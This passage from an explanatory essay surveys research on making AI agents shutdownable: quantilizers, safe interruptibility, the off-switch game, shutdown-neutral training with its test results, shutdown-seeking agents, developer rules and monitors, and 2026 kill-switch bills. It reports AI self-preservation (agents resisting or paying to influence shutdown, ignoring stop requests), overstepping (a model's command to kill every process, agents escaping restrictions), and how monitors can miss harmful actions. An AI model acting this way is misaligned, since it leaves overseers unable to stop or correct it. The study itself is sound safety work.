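In the worst case, every harmful plan is in the top fraction *q*, and dropping the plans outside that fraction makes each remaining plan 1/*q* times as likely. If one clerk in a million would disable the timer, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 would do so at most one time in 10,000.

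The guarantee weakens over a long run. If the agent makes a hundred such choices separately, its chance of ever disabling the timer could reach about 1%. The guarantee is also weak when the agent has to beat people by a wide margin. If the agent needs a plan that only one worker in a billion would think of, *q* has to be about one in a billion, and the bound on harm becomes a billion times the base distribution's harm. Finally, someone has to supply a safe base distribution. Records of agents that learned never to give up would be unsafe, because the quantilizer would keep the most effective of them.

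### Interruptions that teach nothing

The remaining proposals deal with agents that have a reason to avoid being stopped, which training itself can create. In "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong imagined a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, its owners switch it off and carry it indoors. The robot may learn that going outside brings little reward and stay in, although its owners only wanted to keep it dry.

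Whether it learns this depends on how it updates its estimates. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the future reward that the robot expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After receiving a reward *r* and arriving in a new situation *s*′, two standard learning methods adjust this estimate towards different targets, where γ is the discount:

- Q-learning uses *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), the value of the best next action.
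- Sarsa uses *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), the value of the next action that the robot really takes.

Interrupting the robot changes which action it takes but not which one would have been best. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, so interruptions don't bias them, whereas Sarsa uses the action actually taken, so interruptions lower its estimate of the value of going outside. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The proof requires that the robot can still try every action often enough, so people can't interrupt it every time from the start.

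*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes this line of work as making agents that don't resist people changing their actions. These methods stop an agent from learning resistance through experience, but the midnight agent doesn't need to have been switched off before to resist, because it can work out in advance that an agent without power can't finish an upload.

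### Doubt about the goal

A planning agent might still accept shutdown if it isn't sure that its plan is what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked this out in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017). A robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The plan has a value *U* to the person, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. Switching off is worth 0. If the person allows the plan only when *U* is positive, waiting is worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by 0. In symbols,

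E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0),

so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way.

Suppose the midnight agent is about to send its report to customers. It estimates a 60% chance that sending is worth +1 to its user and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. On average, sending is worth 0.2, switching off is worth 0, and waiting for the user's decision is worth 0.6, so the agent has a positive reason to keep the off switch working.

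That reason depends on the user being right often enough. If the agent's confidence is *p* (at least a half) and the user makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth *p* − *e* and sending is worth 2*p* − 1. Waiting is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning the user is less likely to be wrong than the agent. At 60% confidence, the agent defers to a user who errs less than 40% of the time, but at 99% it defers only if the user errs less than 1% of the time. An agent that learns more as it works may therefore become less willing to defer. Agent C, which is certain that only the report matters, would have no reason to wait.

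Thorstad treats this game as support for his view that a request to stop should change what a well-informed agent believes. He also cites a reply by Sven Neth, "Off-switching not guaranteed" (2025). Neth argues that an agent might not value learning more before it acts, and that even an agent that does might not expect to learn what people really prefer.

### Indifference to the length of a run

According to Thornley's theorem, an agent will interfere with its shutdown button if it prefers the button to be pressed or prefers it not to be. To remove that preference, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, aim for agents with preferences only between runs of the same length. If its run ends at midnight, such an agent would rather have filed its report by then than not, and the same is true if its run ends in the morning. But it has no preference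 between a run that ends at midnight and one that ends in the morning.

Thornley and colleagues train an agent by having it play a small game several times in a row and reducing its reward whenever it repeats a run length. A simplified version shows why this favors varying the length. Suppose a run scores 1 if the agent does as well as possible for that length, and each earlier run of the same length multiplies the score by 0.9. Over four rounds, an agent that always picks the long run earns at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, while one that tosses a coin to pick between a long and a short run can earn about 3.71 on average. Thornley and colleagues also make sure that the agent can't tell which round it is in, so it can't plan to alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as it can within it.

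They measure the result with two numbers. In games where the agent collects coins, and where Pr(*l*) is the probability that a run has length *l*,

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(*l*) × (coins it expects to collect in *l* steps) / (most that any policy could expect in *l* steps).

When an agent can choose between two run lengths, its Neutrality is 1 if it picks each half the time and about 0.47 if it picks the longer one 90% of the time.

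Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They report that the trained models scored close to the maximum for Usefulness. They then put the models in an unfamiliar setting where the models could pay to influence when shutdown happened.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing the shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
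| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

These results depend on how the model picks its answers. If the decoding program always picks the most likely choice, the trained models almost never pay to change when they are shut down. If it samples, as many do, the Qwen model still pays about 30% of the time, whereas an agent with no preference about its run length should never pay. The experiment supports the training method, but the models were choosing among options in a test, which is quite different from having the chance to disable a timer during real work.

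Thorstad objects that neutrality wastes useful time. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a longer one yields a hundred, and the agent can extend its run by pressing a button. A neutral agent still chooses the short run half the time, so it averages 50.5 coins instead of a hundred. The usefulness measure leaves out this loss because it compares the agent only with the best policy for the same length. In simple simulated games, neutral agents were 11% or 18% more useful than ordinary ones, depending on the training algorithm, but for the same reason this result doesn't rebut the objection. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and Thorstad calls it a safety tax, meaning performance that developers give up for safety. The tax is lower where people set the length of the run, since the agent then has no need to extend it.

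### Agents that want to be switched off

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson go further in "Shutdown-seeking AI" (2025). They propose making shutdown an agent's only final goal and shutting the agent down once it has done something useful. The midnight agent would then file its report in order to be switched off, and would have no reason to keep running afterwards. An earlier model by Martin and colleagues (2016) includes an agent that heads straight for a state it can never leave, without doing any work first.

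The proposal works only if finishing the task is the agent's easiest way to get switched off. If it finds an easier way, it won't file the report. Goldstein and Robinson see an advantage in this, because an agent that became capable of breaking out of its restrictions would use that ability to turn itself off. It would be worse if people shut the agent down fastest when it misbehaves, because it would then have a reason to threaten them or do damage. To be sure of staying off, an agent might also try to prevent anyone from restarting it, for the same reason that a maximiser keeps checking its report.

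Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem rules out such agents because it requires that an agent neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. Thorstad drops the requirement not to cause the pressing, and doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

### What developers tell and train their models to do

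Developers mostly rely on simpler measures. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, says that a model working on its own should keep to an agreed scope. The scope covers which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must check with someone. It must also include a shutdown timer, a time or condition at which all activity ends unless the user renews permission. The Model Spec also forbids models from adopting self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals in their own right.

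Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) allows Claude to bring its work to an orderly close if it notices that no human is aware that a process is still running, or that activity keeps growing around a question that is already settled. If Claude does continue, it should at least get a person's attention first. Unlike a maximiser, a model with this permission can stop without having to prove that its task is complete.

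Such rules work only as far as training makes models follow them, and agents in Unfinished-Bench often broke rules they had just read. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. It gives no figures for how much memory training helped its long-running model.

OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something the user would not have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents with the new safeguards on, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which timed out before it ran.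 A replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so this is only a rough test. The monitor also sometimes stops legitimate work, and OpenAI has been adjusting it to do so less often.

### The power to stop and the readiness to stop

The monitor gives people more power to stop the model, while the memory training affects how readily the model keeps to limits by itself. A bare re-prompt loop does nothing to keep itself running, so people need only the power to stop it. They can stop a capable agent with an unfinished task only as long as it can't get around their controls, so its readiness to comply matters too. That readiness can vary within a single task. On SWE-bench, the models that Biyani and colleagues tested failed to comply with 0.3% of the earliest requests and 1.2% of the latest, often because the work was nearly done. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% around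 the middle of the task and fell to 1.9% at the end.

The American kill-switch bills of 2026 are about the power to stop AI systems. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains the House bill, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year. Developers would have to maintain the ability to restrict, slow or shut down these systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents, such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out itself.

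The bill would also require a company to preserve the model's weights after an order. For an agent like B, which values running, that could make shutdown more like a pause. If C's report was due that night, preserving the weights would make no difference to C.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to solve problems of this kind. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum. IT Brew notes that switching off a model could disrupt services that depend on it, and that an agent able to escape its restrictions might also be able to disable the switch.

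Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which would let companies decide whether to press the emergency button. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that he tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September and that Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. Paul feared that the requirement would cover ordinary medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead.

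The House bill was still pending in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended. Democrats take control of Congress in 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that any AI legislation will be hard to pass, partly because President Trump opposes measures that could hold the industry back.

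An organisation that uses agents can test power and readiness without waiting for a law. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, in which the organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and lost access to other systems. Checking access matters because an agent may agree to stop while its tools still work. The drill should also be run on several agents working together, because testing agents one at a time can miss what they will do as a group, as the Hugging Face attack showed.
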